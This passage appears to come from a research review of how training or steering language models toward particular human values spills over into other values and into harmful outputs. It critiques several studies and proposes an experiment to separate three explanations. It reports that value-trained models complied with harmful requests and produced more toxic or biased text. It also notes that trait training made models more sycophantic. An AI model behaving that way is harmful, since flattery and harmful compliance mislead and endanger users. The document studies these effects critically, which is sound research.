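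This is weak evidence for the circle, which predicts that neighbouring values rise together and opposite values move in opposite directions. The tax on a single value doesn't show which other values changed with it, or in which direction. Conformity could have a high tax because it rises with security, as the theory predicts, or because it rises with stimulation, which would contradict the theory. Three values picked at random from the ten on the circle would also all be adjacent one time in 12.

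The same hubs appeared for different targets and prompt lengths, so they are less likely to be due to chance. But the tests are not independent, because they use the same scenes and presumably subtract the same initial scores. An accidental correlation in those scores would therefore appear in every test of that model.

Chen and Shen also report that strong correlations often link distant parts of the circle. This would support the theory if those correlations were mainly negative, but Chen and Shen do not compare the sign or strength of the correlations with distance. They could do this with the correlation matrices they already have.

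*Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a more direct test, which steers a model towards each of 20 Schwartz values in turn and measures how its accuracy changes on test questions for each of the other 19. This gives 380 ordered pairs. One of the paper's measures is highest when steering towards a value produces large gains for its neighbours and large losses for its opposites. Unlike a correlation, which is the same in both directions, the test can also show whether steering towards security affects conformity more than steering towards conformity affects security.

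Chen and Shen also report more risk in the hubs. They define risk as "amplification", meaning that a model's responses become more extreme after an intervention. But they label the axis of the supporting chart as the value-level tax, and they equate amplification with that tax in a caption in another version of the paper. Since they selected the hubs for their high taxes, the chart would show a difference whether or not the hubs are riskier.

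Chen and Shen's examples are easier to interpret. In one, a model at a free health fair guides families to the services and offers to watch their children. After an intervention to suppress the value of power, it stands back and lets the families manage on their own. The second response is clearly less helpful, but Chen and Shen chose this example because the change was large.

### Target values and harmful outputs

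Changing a value can also affect behaviour that value scores don't measure. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of Llama-2 7B with Kang and colleagues' value injection method. Fourteen versions had extreme profiles, with one category or one higher-order value rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 had the profiles of European Social Survey respondents, chosen for their similarity to the extreme profiles.

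The researchers first gave the models sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text and had them write ten endings for each. At least one ending was toxic for 31% of the prompts, compared with 17% for the original model and 5% to 6% for models trained on ordinary instructions. Only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments themselves scored above 50% on an automatic toxicity measure.

The values may not have caused this increase. Describing a value profile in the prompt, without any training, left the toxicity rate at 18%, so the increase may come more from training on arguments about controversial subjects than from the profile. A control model trained on the same arguments with its original values, like the one Nie and colleagues used, would test this. The evidence that the values increased bias is stronger. The original model wrote negatively about disadvantaged groups in 8% of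 cases, compared with 16% with a profile in the prompt and 18% after value training. The increase was much smaller in Gemma-3 27B, a larger and newer model, where value training raised the rate from 17% to 18%.

Choi and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests from two collections and used regression to relate each value's level to the share of harmful answers.

| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about | Explanation offered |
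|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – | Pleasure-seeking goes with risky behaviour and rejection of legal norms |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations | Insults assert dominance, but training arguments about power often oppose violence |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content | Success depends on social approval |
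| Self-direction | Sexual content | – | Self-directed people pursue sexual satisfaction more actively |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – | Universalism goes with political activism, and deception might seem to serve the common good |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity | Thrill-seeking can lead to attacks on others, but training arguments about entrapment are strict on crime |
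| Conformity | Political campaigning | – | Loyalty to a group can turn into attacks on outsiders |
| Security | – | Improper financial advice | Caution about risk |

Choi and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a person's values tends to behave like a person with those values, but some of their results fit this better than others. In one human study they cite, people who valued power were more inclined to violence, but the models trained towards power gave fewer harmful answers about violence. They attribute this mismatch to the content of the training arguments, and say the link between universalism and deception needs more investigation. An account that uses psychology to explain some results and training data to explain others can fit almost any pattern. The study also covered 250 combinations of value and type of harm, so about 12 would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

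They then told the models to disregard a value that had been linked to a type of harm. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For requests about adult content, telling the value-trained models to disregard self-direction reduced the average score from 4.10 to 2.45, while an ordinary instruction to be safe reduced it only to 2.87. In Gemma-2 9B, which had no value training, the instruction about self-direction barely changed the score (4.22 to 4.15), while the safety instruction reduced it to 2.94.

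This suggests that the trained models' values affected their answers. But the researchers did not try telling the models to disregard an unrelated value, and any instruction to hold back might make a model more cautious, whichever value it names.

### Three explanations of spillover

One explanation is that values are linked inside the model. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) treats them as causally related, so steering one may change others. If the links resemble those in people, the effect on each other value should depend on its position in the value circle. The best evidence for this comes from Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, although the models were playing people in that experiment.

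Links between values inside a model can also differ from those in people. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared how models represent moral, grammatical and economic good. Moral value influenced the models' judgements of grammar and economic worth more than it influences people's. When the researchers removed the activation directions associated with morality, this extra influence disappeared. Such an experiment gives stronger evidence of an internal link than a correlation between scores, because it shows how changing one part of the model affects another.

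Spillover could also come from the texts that researchers use to change the model. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* describes models trained with DPO towards 15 traits, such as honesty, empathy and curiosity. For each trait, the researchers chose pairs of responses in which only one expressed it and trained the model to prefer that one. The training also increased the expression of related traits and sometimes of contrasting ones. Two judge models found an average of about five of the 15 traits in each preferred response. A model trained to prefer honest responses may therefore also learn traits that tend to accompany honesty, unless the rejected responses express them equally.

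Such side effects can be beneficial. Training towards positive traits made these models safer overall, although every trait made them more validating and sycophantic.

If mixed texts cause the spillover, it should follow what the training data says, even where that contradicts the value circle. Two of Choi and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. In one, models trained towards stimulation gave fewer harmful answers about crime, which the arguments about entrapment explain better than the psychology of thrill-seeking does.

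The remaining possibility is that the scoring creates the connection. If a judge model counts one refusal as evidence of security, conformity and benevolence, it will report a single change in behaviour as changes in three values. Chen and Shen prevent the simplest form of double counting by putting each item in only one category, but their actions can still overlap in meaning. An action written to express "obedient", a conformity item, may also express "social order", a security item. A model that starts choosing actions that express social order more often would then score higher on conformity too. Chen and Shen had 27 people check a sample of the data, and they rated the actions 4.2 out of 5 on average for expressing the intended value. The questionnaire did not ask whether an action also expressed another value.

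If scoring causes the spillover, it should shrink when researchers remove test items that overlap in meaning or use a judge that divides the content differently. It should not depend on how they changed the model.

Kim and colleagues find that when a prompt asks a model to strongly favor universalism and reject benevolence, benevolence usually ends up near neutral. The model may link the two values, the definitions in the prompt may overlap, or the judge may count concern for everyone as concern for family and friends. Many results fit all three explanations.

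An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the training texts and the test items independently. Suppose researchers train a model towards security and want to know why conformity rises. In one set of training texts, people stay safe by obeying rules, such as traffic laws. In the other, they stay safe without following any rule, for instance by keeping spare food in the house. One set of conformity test items covers cases where obedience makes people safer, and the other covers cases where it has nothing to do with safety, such as a dress code. The table shows which explanations predict a rise in conformity in each case.

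| Training texts for security | Test items where obedience brings safety | Test items where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety through obeying rules | Linked values, mixed texts or shared scoring | Linked values or mixed texts |
| Safety without rules | Linked values or shared scoring | Linked values only |

More than one cause could operate at once, so the size of the rise in each cell matters, not just whether there is one. The training sets could follow the model of Jin and colleagues' matched pairs of texts, which differ mainly in the target value. People would still have to check the texts for both values, because a reader may see conformity in a text where the writer saw none.
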